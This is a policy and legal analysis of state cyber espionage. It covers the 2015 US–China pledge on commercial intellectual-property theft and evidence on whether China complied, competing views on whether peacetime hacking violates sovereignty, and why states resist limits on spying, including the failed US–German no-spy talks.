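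American intelligence chiefs spoke of the OPM breach with open admiration. Michael Hayden, who had run both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, said that if he had been able to take the equivalent Chinese records, "I would not have thought twice", and that the breach was "not shame on China" (Wittes, 2015, *Michael Hayden*). James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" (Federal News Network, *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*). The same week, Vice-President Joe Biden and Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew publicly complained about the theft of business secrets. The law firm Akin Gump noted the contrast in *OPM and Where The Lines Are* (2015).

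On 10 September, Clapper warned Congress against imposing sanctions for espionage, citing the saying about people who live in glass houses. Welna (2015) reported that the administration had announced no sanctions over the OPM theft. At another hearing on 29 September, Clapper described the OPM breach as theft or espionage, not an attack, and added, "We, too, practice cyberespionage", according to Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* (2015). He also said the government had made no definite statement about who was behind it. His reason, according to a report quoted in TaoSecurity's *Attribution* (2015), was that officials were not fully confident about where the operation came from, who carried it out and who ordered it.

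At the end of August, the press reported that the administration was preparing economic sanctions against Chinese people and companies over commercial theft. On 16 September, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*). Six days later, at the start of his American tour, Xi said in Seattle that his government would not condone hacking or commercial theft (Lorenzetti 2015, *China's president wants to work with the U.S. to fight cybercrime*).

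The negotiators may have been working on a different pledge. Just before the summit, the New York Times reported talks on a promise not to be the first to cripple the other country's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. Roll Call's *U.S., China Negotiating Cyber Arms Agreement* (2015) quotes the newspaper as expecting a first agreement to leave out both intellectual property and the personnel records. The two presidents instead announced a pledge against stealing intellectual property, and on infrastructure they only welcomed the UN experts' report. As the newspaper expected, the agreement did not cover the personnel records.

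### What the wording covers

Each government published the pledge, which is not a treaty, in its own list of summit results, with identical English wording. According to The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", a term that includes trade secrets and other confidential business information. But the pledge covers such theft only if the state acts "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

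Because of the word "knowingly", a government does not break the pledge if its citizens hack on their own account. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he completely understood. He wanted China not to sponsor the theft and to take reports of it seriously. "Cyber-enabled" excludes older methods, such as bribing an engineer to carry out the plans on paper. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a second version of the pledge in its trade section. That version covers theft by any means, but in it the two countries only affirm what states "should not" do.

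The clause about intent largely determines which thefts the pledge covers. Unlike norm (f), which concerns damage to critical infrastructure, the pledge doesn't specify a protected kind of target. It doesn't forbid any particular technique either.

| What a state's hackers copy | Who is meant to benefit | Does the pledge forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel files from a foreign government | The state's intelligence service | No |
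| Fighter plans from an aircraft manufacturer | The state's air force | No |
| A secret drug formula from a pharmaceutical company | A rival drug company | Yes |
| The same formula from a government laboratory | A rival drug company | Yes |
| Chip designs from a manufacturer | A national programme to catch up in technology | Disputed |

The victim of the last theft sees only that someone has copied the chip designs. To show a breach of the pledge, the victim's government would need to know why the hackers' superiors wanted the designs, and the best evidence of that is inside the other state. If the designs turn up in a competitor's product two years later, that suggests a commercial motive but does not prove it, because an army may have ordered the theft and passed the files on afterwards.

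Both leaders stated the pledge more loosely in speech than in the written text. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama shortens the intent clause to "for commercial advantage". Xi, through his interpreter, omits the clause and renounces the "online theft of intellectual properties". Taken literally, Xi's wording promises more than the text, since a weapons design can be intellectual property. The written version is the better guide because both governments published it.

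Burke writes that no Chinese leader had recognised the American distinction between commercial and security hacking before. But neither president explained where the boundary between them was. The United States also gave up nothing by its own account, since Obama said at the same news conference that it did not spy for commercial gain.

The two sides set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that was to meet twice a year. The ministers were to review how promptly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity. Their stated tasks did not include checking whether the theft had stopped. Obama said that the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and that he could still impose sanctions, including for past hacking.

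### From two countries to the G20

Within two months, the G20, whose members include Russia, India and Brazil, had adopted much of the same wording. At Antalya, Turkey, in November 2015, G20 leaders declared that "no country should conduct or support" ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property, and they copied the intent clause word for word. They left out "knowingly", which makes their text stricter as written, but they also used the weaker "should" where the two presidents had used "will".

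Burke doubts that the G20 would have gone so far without the earlier agreement. By some estimates, China was responsible for more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage, so a norm without China would have missed most of it. Several American allies sought similar promises from Beijing. Australia obtained one in April 2017, according to *Careful what you wish for* (2018), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

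Russia and China had therefore accepted a limit on spying at the G20 that the UN norms do not contain. The limit was easy to accept because every government could still spy for its own security and decide for itself what its security required.

### FireEye's count

The best public figures on compliance come from FireEye's 2016 study, which covered 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or in support of Chinese state interests. FireEye used break-ins it had investigated and data from its customers' security systems, and counted 262 successful remote entries into victims' networks between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries.

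Monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But a senior American official told Reuters that the government was still making its assessment, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

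The official had good reason to be careful. FireEye counted intrusions into public bodies as well as companies, whatever the hackers were after, so its total includes plenty of spying the pledge allows. The analysts also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups to the same degree. Some were military units, but others were contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals. The monthly chart shows "active" compromises, which probably means an intruder who stayed for six months appears in it six times. If so, the line would also fall if victims removed intruders faster.

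FCW also contrasts 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013 with only 13 after September 2015. This exaggerates the change, because the first number includes all the groups FireEye was tracking, while the second includes only those it saw break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Others were active in Russia and around the Pacific.

FireEye's list of intrusions into companies after the summit shows how hard the intent clause is to apply. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Another prepared to remove a European consulting firm's files on technology used in American military projects. Three groups got into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them. Navigation software has both civilian and military uses, and FireEye's analysts wrote that they could not classify the espionage in such cases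 without knowing how the thief would use the data. FireEye did not report seeing business secrets leave the network after the pledge in any of the list's ten entries, so the list contains no proven breach of the pledge, though the analysts may have missed some transfers.

FireEye had little commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking, because it sold protection against hackers. In the summer of 2016 it cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. International Business Times UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016) reported the company's explanation that its investigations had become shorter and smaller. FireEye could have used a decline in hacking to excuse disappointing sales, but the study had appeared before those results.

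### Why the intrusions fell

The pledge cannot have caused most of the drop, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. FireEye saw a further dip just before Xi's visit and suspected that someone in China had arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

American pressure fits the dates better. The count was still above 70 in April 2014, 14 months after the Mandiant report, so publicity alone had not been enough. The United States indicted the five officers the following month, and the decline started soon afterwards. One group that had broken into many American organisations up to 2014 then seems to have left them alone, but it kept breaking into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. That looks like a response to Washington in particular. Kevin Mandia, the head of FireEye, also partly credited the threat of sanctions.

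Xi had his own reasons to restrain the hackers. He was running an anti-corruption campaign against officers who used state resources for private ends, which could include hacking companies for money. He was also bringing scattered cyber units under central control, and at the end of 2015 he put them into a new branch of the armed forces, the Strategic Support Force. The new force came too late to explain a decline that started in 2014, but the anti-corruption campaign had begun when he took power in late 2012. Burke mentions the theory that Xi accepted the pledge because it helped with this clean-up and with a move to quieter, more skilful hacking, and that he never meant to keep it for long.

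FireEye's figures would also have fallen if the hackers had only become better at hiding. At least one group did switch to stealthier tools after a report exposed its old ones in late 2014. But the analysts saw no coordinated change of method, and another group kept the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016 while it broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. Better concealment probably explains part of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of a fall of more than 90 per cent across dozens of groups with different habits and skills.

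FireEye concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been going on for years, which seems right. The indictments and the threat of sanctions probably did more than the pledge to reduce the hacking, and they also helped bring the pledge about.

### The accusations of 2018

In March 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) finished an investigation of Chinese trade practices and alleged that China had broken the 2015 agreement. In his memorandum ordering action on tariffs, in the Federal Register (2018), President Trump stated that China conducts and supports theft from the networks of American companies, including theft of trade secrets, technical data and negotiating positions. He added that the thefts serve China's "military modernization" as well as its economic development. The pledge allows theft for the armed forces, so this difference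 in purpose matters a great deal under it, though it may not matter for a decision on tariffs.

Other parts of the government were slower to accuse China. In July, the State Department said only that it was monitoring China's adherence to the agreement and might seek further dialogue (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official who had been Trump's cybersecurity coordinator, said that the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (The Washington Times, 2018). That month, USTR claimed that the thefts had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March. Its evidence included a security company's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply (FreightWaves, *USTR*), but that finding is weak evidence of who ordered the attacks or why.

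Prosecutors brought more specific allegations, but these too left gaps in the case that China had broken the pledge. In November 2017, the Justice Department charged three men at a Chinese security firm with stealing from companies that included Siemens and the navigation business Trimble. The Trimble files concerned a commercial product and were stolen in January 2016, after the pledge, but the indictment did not allege that the Chinese state was behind the theft. In December 2018, prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said that China had broken the pledge. But the charges were computer intrusion, fraud and identity theft, so prosecutors would not have had to prove that anyone intended to help Chinese companies. The same hackers had allegedly taken the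 personal data of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which is the kind of theft that Clapper had called espionage.

American complaints continued after Trump's first term. In 2024, USTR wrote that China had "even become more aggressive" in acquiring foreign technology, particularly through hacking.

### Collapse or compliance

Lewis now writes that the agreement "collapsed after a few months", when Chinese state and private hackers resumed commercial espionage and the United States did not object. He blames a disagreement about what national security justified. Both governments thought it legitimate to spy on a company for security reasons, but the Chinese argued that security also justified stealing purely commercial technology to build up their country's technological base. On that view, hardly any theft of advanced technology would breach the pledge. Lewis adds that Beijing could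 not or would not control private thieves, who also stole from Chinese competitors.

He was more positive in July 2018, when he said of the agreement, "Most people think it's holding", and worried that the trade war would destroy it (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). He may have changed his mind as later investigations uncovered older break-ins. Even so, a collapse within months is hard to reconcile with FireEye's figures, which were still very low in May 2016. Segal (2022), in *Hearing on China's Cyber Capabilities*, is vaguer about the date, saying that the American strategy "appeared to succeed briefly in 2015" but that Chinese state-backed hacking continued. Most of the evidence would fit a return to commercial theft in 2016 or 2017 that was first publicly noticed in 2018.

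The CNAS commentary disagreed in April 2018, a month after USTR's accusation, finding fairly limited evidence of Chinese intrusions that obviously broke the terms of the agreement. But it said that Chinese groups had made use of the vague wording, and that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged China to work through hackers whose connection to the state it could deny.

CNAS was judging whether anyone could prove a breach of the text, while Lewis was judging whether China had stopped the behaviour the Americans wanted to end. They can both be right, because the intent clause leaves room for a state to resume large-scale technology theft and say each time that its security required it. Burke thinks Washington later made this argument easier for China, because the Trump administration began to treat economic security as part of national security. He also suggests that Xi may have seen the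 pledge as a personal understanding with Obama, which ended when Obama left office.

### Lewis's proposal for a UN norm

Although the pledge failed, Lewis wants to bring it to the UN. In his 2026 article, he proposes that member states commit not to use government agencies or proxies to steal intellectual property by cyber means for commercial benefit. He sees this as a way to get espionage onto the agenda. Diplomats who refuse to discuss spying might be willing to discuss commercial crime, and the G20 has already endorsed similar language.

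Lewis does not expect quick agreement, since powerful states are unwilling to let the First Committee take up espionage. International inspection of hacking would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. He thinks there is no room at present for any new UN norm, so he would have the Global Mechanism discuss the idea and build shared knowledge.

His wording would improve on the 2015 text by naming proxies, which directly covers the contractors and other deniable hackers that worried CNAS. But "for commercial benefit" is still a test of purpose, and he does not say who would decide whether a theft was commercial or a matter of national security. He says the original agreement broke down mainly over that question.

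Lewis looks to the Missile Technology Control Regime as a model of accountability. It is a non-binding arrangement in which governments limit the spread of missiles and share intelligence about breaches. He says breaches have been very few because the members agree on how dangerous missile proliferation is. China and the United States did not agree on how dangerous the theft of commercial technology was.

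## The law on peacetime spying, and why states resist limits on it

No treaty limits spying in peacetime, and the limit the United States and China agreed on commercial theft was a political promise. The laws of war deal with spies but apply only in armed conflict. Lawyers therefore judge peacetime espionage by general principles, and they disagree. Some think states may spy because no rule forbids it. Others think the law does not address spying itself but may forbid the method used. A minority holds that hacking into a computer in another country always violates that country's sovereignty.

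If it was lawful for the hacker to copy an electricity company's network plans in March, the victim's government can respond only with lawful unfriendly acts, such as expelling diplomats. If it was unlawful, the government can demand that the spying stop and may resort to countermeasures. The spying state would also lose its defence under paragraph 10 of the 2015 UN report, which protects only lawful conduct.

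### The argument that states may spy

The argument that peacetime spying is legal goes back to the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ). The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, and France objected when Turkey prosecuted a French officer. The court ruled that Turkey had broken no rule, and said that states keep "a wide measure of discretion" except where a rule prohibits something. On this principle, anyone who calls spying illegal has to find the rule against it.

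Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, argued in a March 2020 speech, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, that international law "does not prohibit espionage per se", even if it involves some physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory. No treaty prohibits it, and the many known cases of states spying suggested to him that no customary rule does either. A customary rule needs both a general practice and a belief among states that the law requires that practice. It is hard to show that states believe the law forbids something they keep doing.

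Secrecy is a serious problem for the argument that custom gives states a positive right to spy. In *Shades of Grey* (2023), Broeders and Kavanagh quote the lawyer A. H. Perina's view that secret acts cannot count as evidence of custom. A government that neither confirms nor denies an operation makes no legal claim that others could accept or dispute. This matters less to Ney, who needs to show only that no rule prohibits spying. But his argument fails if a general rule, such as respect for sovereignty, already covers hacking.

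### The Tallinn Manual

Under Rule 32 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", but "the method by which it is carried out might do so". The manual, a 2017 study by international lawyers, followed the 2013 *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare and extended its coverage to peacetime. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia, sponsored both. Neither manual binds any government, but lawyers in this field usually start from them.

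The rule distinguishes a hacker's purpose from his methods. If he copies the electricity company's plans and leaves everything working, most of the manual's experts would find no breach. If his software wrecks the company's servers while he is breaking in, the damage may violate sovereignty, even though he only wanted the files. Most of the experts thought that a spying purpose could not excuse such a method, while a minority thought that espionage creates an exception for certain operations that would otherwise be illegal.

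The manual does not treat the theft of business secrets as a separate legal category. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that customary international law does not ban economic espionage, and there is no consensus that the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property protects trade secrets against foreign states. The 2015 promises therefore went beyond existing law.

Rule 32 does not settle the main dispute, which is whether a state may break into a foreign server if it causes no damage. Under the rule, the legality of spying depends on the method used, and the break-in is itself a method that may be unlawful. The first manual's experts could not agree on whether an intrusion without physical damage violates sovereignty. Most of the second manual's experts thought that merely obtaining data does not.

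### Remote intrusion as a breach of sovereignty

Russell Buchan, an international lawyer, defends the opposite view in a chapter of *International Cyber Norms*, edited by Osula and Rõigas (2016). He also relies on the *Lotus* judgment, but cites a different passage, where the court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it.

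Buchan's argument has three steps. First, entering another state's territory without permission is unlawful even if the intruder does no harm. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ ruled against Britain for sending warships into Albanian waters to gather evidence of illegal minelaying, and Buchan reads the judgment as holding that the entry alone was the breach. Courts and governments treat flights by foreign spy planes the same way. Second, cyberspace depends on cables, routers and servers located in some state's territory, whoever owns them. Third, a hacker who breaks into a server acts where the server is. Copying the electricity company's plans would therefore violate the sovereignty of the country where the company keeps them.

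*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry, 2024) adds that the hacker is doing something only the local authorities may normally do. In many countries, the police would need a court order to read the same files. The paper also cites the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. American officials called its presence "a clear violation of our sovereignty", although they did not claim it had damaged anything.

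A critic can answer that warships, planes and balloons physically cross a border, while the hacker stays at home. In 2021, the United States argued that remote operations on foreign computers are not unlawful in themselves, and that the "very design of the Internet" may lead to some encroachment on other countries. The argument about design is weaker for espionage than for ordinary traffic, because an email may pass through a third country without anyone choosing the route, whereas the hacker chose the electricity company and stole a password to get in.

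A more serious difficulty for Buchan is that governments often complain about spying but rarely call it illegal. He cites the reactions to Edward Snowden's disclosures, when President Rousseff told the General Assembly that such intrusion was "a breach of international law". Germany called the American conduct "completely unacceptable", which Buchan also reads as a legal rebuke. That reading seems too generous, since a government can find an ally's conduct unacceptable without thinking it unlawful. Buchan also warns against reading too much into such statements.

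Territorial sovereignty also leaves a gap when a government keeps its files on servers abroad. Buchan tries to close it with the principle of non-intervention, which protects a state's freedom to decide its own affairs. In a provisional order in 2014, the ICJ found it plausible that East Timor had a right to protect papers that Australian agents had seized from its lawyer's office in Australia. But a forbidden intervention normally requires coercion, which the court described in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986 as interference with a state's free choices. Reading a ministry's email does not force the ministry to do anything. Buchan considers this understanding of coercion too narrow, but most writers accept it, and his argument from territory is stronger.

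### How national positions divide

A customary rule depends on what states accept, so governments' published views matter more than scholars'. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by October 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that 17 NATO members had done so individually by early 2026. The African Union adopted a joint position on behalf of its 55 members in early 2024.

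The table applies the main positions, mostly as Terry classifies them, to the copying of the electricity company's plans.

| View of sovereignty | Who holds it | Does copying the plans breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| A principle, not a rule that a state can break | United Kingdom | No |
| A rule, but a breach requires some harm or effect | Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Netherlands, United States | Probably not |
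| A rule that any unauthorised intrusion breaks | African Union, Brazil, France, Iran, Poland, Switzerland | Apparently yes |
| A rule that espionage may break in some circumstances | Costa Rica | Possibly |

The British view is unusual. In 2018, the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that sovereignty only explains why other rules exist, such as the ban on intervention, and that a cyber operation is illegal only if it breaks one of those rules. France, Germany and Canada have rejected this view, and Britain added a reservation when NATO affirmed in 2020 that sovereignty is a rule. Ney saw similarities between the British view and his department's, but in 2021 the United States took a more cautious position, accepting that some operations below the level of force or intervention could violate international law.

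France and Iran define breaches of sovereignty broadly. CCDCOE quotes France as finding a breach in "any unauthorised penetration" of a state's systems, and Iran as saying that "unlawful intrusion" into public or private networks may qualify. Costa Rica addressed spying directly in 2023, writing that "in some circumstances, cyber espionage may amount to a breach of State sovereignty". Temple Law School's *A Victim's Perspective on International Law in Cyberspace* calls Costa Rica the first state to take this position so clearly, and contrasts it with Germany, Japan, Poland and Israel, which did not expressly link surveillance to violations of sovereignty.

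Poland therefore appears to oppose a harm threshold but has not said that surveillance is illegal. France's position is even less clear. Broeders and Kavanagh quote a French paper that calls cyber espionage "not illegal in international law", though it may break the law when linked to a wrongful act. Yet if any penetration breaches sovereignty, it is hard to see how most hacking for intelligence could be legal. France may mean that gathering secrets is lawful but breaking in to get them is not, or it may want to condemn foreign intrusions without giving up its own. So not every state that objects to any intrusion is committed to a ban on spying.

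Terry also counts Russia and China on this side, because both objected to a clause in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime that sometimes lets a state access data in another country without that country's consent. Their objections are weak evidence of how they view espionage. The clause concerns open cooperation in criminal investigations, and a government can oppose it without accepting any limit on its intelligence services.

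The African position is clearer. It rejects any threshold of harm, so even an intrusion that only obtains data is unlawful under it. Kevin Jon Heller welcomed this position in Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). He acknowledged that most scholars reject the view he shares with Buchan, but wrote, "We now have 55 more states that agree with us." Terry describes African states as more vulnerable to cyber espionage than the states that conduct most of it, which gives them a reason to want such a rule.

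Because opinion is so divided, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Ney thinks those who want a prohibition must show that states have accepted one, and he points to states' silence about countless known intrusions. Terry thinks sovereignty already prohibits intrusion, so those who want an exception for espionage must show that states have accepted it. Neither side has enough support to prove what the other demands. Even the legal weight of states' published positions is uncertain, according to a study described in Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*. The law on remote intrusion without damage is unsettled, although the states with the largest intelligence services generally act as if it permits them to spy.

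### Why states resist limits

**Every capable state gains from spying.** Governments make better decisions if they know what rivals can do and what they intend. Hacking has made this knowledge easier to get, because states now keep so much information on networks and a hacker can often steal it without leaving home or being identified. But every government that spies is also a target, so it benefits overall only if it gains more than it loses.

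Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two rivals gains 5 points from reading the other's files and loses 3 when the other reads its own. Mutual spying leaves each 2 points better off, so neither wants a ban. If the loss is 7, mutual spying leaves each 2 points worse off, and both would benefit from a ban. But each would still be tempted to cheat, because it would gain 5 points and lose none if the other obeyed. The usefulness of espionage therefore explains resistance to a ban only while states believe they come out ahead from mutual spying, and otherwise the obstacle is cheating.

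**Nobody can verify that a state is limiting its spying.** The victim may never learn that its files were copied. To prove that a state had stopped spying, an inspector would need access to its intelligence services' networks, which no government would allow. Ilina Georgieva, a researcher on cyber norms, also notes in *The unexpected norm-setters* (2020) that a verifiable treaty would restrict a state's own offensive capabilities.

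States do sometimes catch each other spying, however, and their intelligence services have better tools than companies like Mandiant. In 2017, hackers published a tool they had stolen from the NSA. It looked for signs of 45 kinds of malware on computers the agency had broken into. Researchers in Budapest matched 23 of them to known samples, including Russian, Chinese and North Korean tools. Such detection could support a limited promise, as it did in the dispute over commercial theft, but it could not easily support a complete ban, because the NSA had to hack into the computers before it could look for other spies. States accepted norm (f) even though it has no inspectors either, so the lack of verification doesn't explain well why they refuse to promise limits on spying, though it is a good reason not to rely on such a promise.

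**Espionage has no agreed definition.** Broeders and Kavanagh describe how UN member states tried to define intelligence for peacekeeping missions. Their views conflicted so much that they gave up, coined the term "peacekeeping-intelligence" and worked on its procedures instead. Governments disagree in particular about whether intelligence means only collecting information or also includes covert action, such as sabotage and propaganda. A ban without a definition might cover a diplomat who cultivates a talkative official, or an agency that buys location data from an advertising company. Each government could read the ban as outlawing its rival's methods and permitting its own.

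The lack of a definition of espionage is a problem for a ban on all spying, but not for a narrower limit. States could name a specific act and target, such as copying patients' records from hospitals, without defining espionage. The UN experts agreed on norm (f) even though governments had no common list of critical infrastructure. The lack of a definition looks more like a result of governments' unwillingness to discuss spying than a cause of it.

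A ban on peacetime spying would apply equally to every state, but those with the strongest intelligence services would lose most. The United States has 18 intelligence agencies, and American companies run many of the networks and platforms that the rest of the world uses, so it would give up far more than a country with a small intelligence service. *Governing Cyberspace* (Broeders and van den Berg, 2020) says that cyberspace offers a possible strategic advantage above all to the most capable states. These are also the states whose consent matters most at the UN. *The geopolitical representations of international law in the international negotiations* (Géry, Douzet and Delerue, 2020) finds that even the principle of sovereignty is hard to negotiate, because a rule that protects a state at home may restrict what it does abroad.

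But the states most capable of spying also have a lot worth stealing, which is why the United States wanted the pledge on commercial theft. A powerful state may well accept a limit that protects its own secrets and forbids little of its spying. It has no such reason to stop collecting political and military intelligence.

**Spying can steady relations.** A government that can count its rival's missiles is less likely to build too many of its own out of fear. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union protested against American spy satellites, and its UN representative called the observation of state secrets an intrusion "regardless of the means" (quoted in Buchan's chapter). But in the arms-control agreements of 1972, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which in practice included those satellites. The Soviet Union had come to accept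 spying that let each side check the other's compliance. At a seminar that Broeders and Kavanagh report, one expert argued that intelligence still contributes to stability by improving decisions and giving states a way to release tension.

The comparison with satellites works less well for hacking. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot disable the missile. A hacker inside the missile's command network might be able to gather intelligence and disable the missile, and the defenders cannot tell which he intends. Broeders and Kavanagh list this ambiguity among the features of cyber intelligence that may cause escalation. The argument from stability is therefore a good reason to tolerate spying on a rival's plans and forces, but a much weaker reason to tolerate hacking into systems that the intruder could also shut down. It hardly applies to business secrets.

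**States that signed a ban and kept spying would risk being exposed as hypocrites.** Most countries punish foreign spies at home and send their own abroad. Silence lets them do both without defending the contradiction. Under a ban, any leak about their spying would show that they had broken their word, and secrets now leak sooner than they used to. Broeders and Kavanagh cite Peter Swire, a member of President Obama's review group on surveillance, who called this the "declining half-life of secrets".

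Governments are already open to this charge, though, because they condemn particular foreign operations while their own services carry out similar ones. A state that signed a narrow limit it meant to keep would have less to fear from a leak than it does now. *The Sound of Silence*, a paper on the law of peacetime cyber operations, argues that states' silence should be judged separately for cyber attacks, espionage and information operations, and that it can sometimes be constructive. Silence about spying may help two rivals avoid a crisis, but it leaves the victims without a rule to cite.

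### The US–German talks of 2013–2014

Germany and the United States were allies whose intelligence services worked closely together, so they seemed among the states most likely to agree on limits to spying. In August 2013, two months after the first Snowden stories, Angela Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, announced that the two countries would negotiate a "no-spy" agreement. The German government wanted each country to promise not to spy on the other, conduct economic espionage, break the other's laws or harm the other's national interests. In October, reports that the NSA had targeted Merkel's mobile phone made the matter more urgent, and she sent her foreign policy adviser, Christoph Heusgen, to Washington with other officials.

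The White House said it was not monitoring Merkel's communications and would not do so. It did not deny having done so before, and it refused to make a more general promise. In February 2014, Obama said publicly that the United States had no-spy agreements with no country, and he repeated the point when Merkel visited Washington in May. By then the talks had failed. Emails between German and American officials, which German media published in 2015, suggest that Washington had never offered the broad agreement that Pofalla described.

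American officials worried that if Germany got a no-spy agreement, other allies in Europe and Asia would want one too. This fits the argument that states with the strongest intelligence services have the most to lose, since they would give up much more intelligence if they had to extend a promise from one country to thirty. The demand to respect German law would also have affected operations against third parties. Some of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had lived in Hamburg, and the United States did not want to depend entirely on German agencies to watch people like them.

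The main obstacle seems to have been that the United States valued its freedom to spy more than it valued German goodwill. Verification and the definition of espionage probably mattered less, since Germany wanted the promise even though it could not have inspected the NSA, and both sides understood well enough what they were discussing.

Germany did obtain a narrower commitment. In January 2014, Obama announced that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose. This covered leaders but not German ministries or companies. Obama could make the commitment without negotiating a treaty or giving up much intelligence, and a later president could withdraw it.

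The episode also illustrates the danger of hypocrisy. Merkel had said that spying among friends was unacceptable, but in 2015 German media reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had spied on friendly governments. A mutual agreement would have required Germany to stop that spying too.

Washington later accepted restrictions on its surveillance when European courts gave it a commercial reason to. The threat to transatlantic business won Europeans more than Merkel's appeal to friendship had. In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement that allowed companies to send personal data to the United States, partly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. In October 2022, President Biden ordered that signals intelligence, the interception of communications, be necessary and proportionate, and created a way for EU citizens to complain. As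 Broeders and Kavanagh report, this made possible a new data agreement in 2023, although critics doubted that it would survive in court. The order protects personal data, not state or business secrets.

### How intelligence agencies make their own norms

Georgieva argues that intelligence agencies work out expectations among themselves while diplomats avoid the subject. The argument is based on an NSA tool that searched for other countries' malware. The team behind the tool was called Territorial Dispute, and according to press accounts, the NSA set it up after Chinese hackers stole designs for an American fighter plane in 2007. When operators found another intelligence service on a computer they had hacked, the software gave them instructions to investigate further, ask a supervisor for advice or withdraw immediately, depending on what they had found.

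Georgieva sees a norm in these instructions, in Katzenstein's sense of a shared expectation. The agencies assume that others will be on the same networks, try to avoid open confrontation, and regard this conduct as normal for their profession. Their governments talk about responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but other states learn what is tolerable in practice from what the agencies do.

There is less evidence that agencies share a norm than that they follow a routine. Georgieva acknowledges that the leaked instructions describe only the NSA, and infers the attitudes of other agencies partly from their presence on the same machines. An NSA operator who finds another service on a machine might withdraw simply to avoid detection. To show that a norm exists, researchers would need some sign that agencies disapprove when another service breaks the pattern.

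Georgieva's broader point is more convincing. On Katzenstein's definition, an unwritten practice can be a norm if everyone expects it, and espionage comes closer to meeting that definition than several of the UN's eleven norms do. A diplomat who proposes a limit on spying would therefore have to change an established practice, and the intelligence agencies that maintain it do not take part in the negotiations. Georgieva wants those who design cyber norms to consider the agencies' role from the start.

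Such practices do not automatically become law, since secret conduct does not count as evidence of custom. Leaks change this by making the conduct public, so that governments can object, defend it or say nothing. Governments can then cite silence to claim that no prohibition exists, as Ney did.

### Calls for an open discussion

Broeders and Kavanagh want states to discuss intelligence operations openly. They argue that the habit of ignoring espionage dates from a time when spies mostly targeted governments. Today's operations are much larger and pass through private companies' networks, software and supply chains. Hacking tools also leak from the agencies that make them, and criminals and other states then use them in their own attacks. The resulting harm falls on people who gain nothing from the intelligence.

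They propose informal meetings, not a ban, starting with like-minded governments. Some meetings would bring together officials and outside experts, and others would include only experts. Participants could compare what each country means by espionage and covert action, and apply international law and the UN norms to real cases. They could also discuss the rules for organisations that combine spying with military operations, such as Britain's National Cyber Force, and how artificial intelligence affects espionage. Larger groups of states would join later.

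A discussion among like-minded states would be limited by the absence of Russia and China, and its participants might agree mainly on what their rivals should stop doing. Broeders and Kavanagh accept that the permanent members of the Security Council would probably resist an open debate on the law, and they did not expect the UN talks of the time to take up intelligence operations directly. But states can meet informally without giving up a source or admitting to an operation. Governments could begin by saying which targets they want other states' spies to leave alone, and then consider whether they would leave the same targets alone themselves.

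## Spying inside critical infrastructure from 2020 to 2026, and how governments responded

Governments seldom say which foreign spying they will tolerate. Four large operations, disclosed between 2020 and 2024, pushed the United States and its allies to address the question at least partly. Russian hackers reached thousands of networks through the American software company SolarWinds. Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers worldwide. Two more Chinese groups, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, entered American utilities and telephone companies, respectively.

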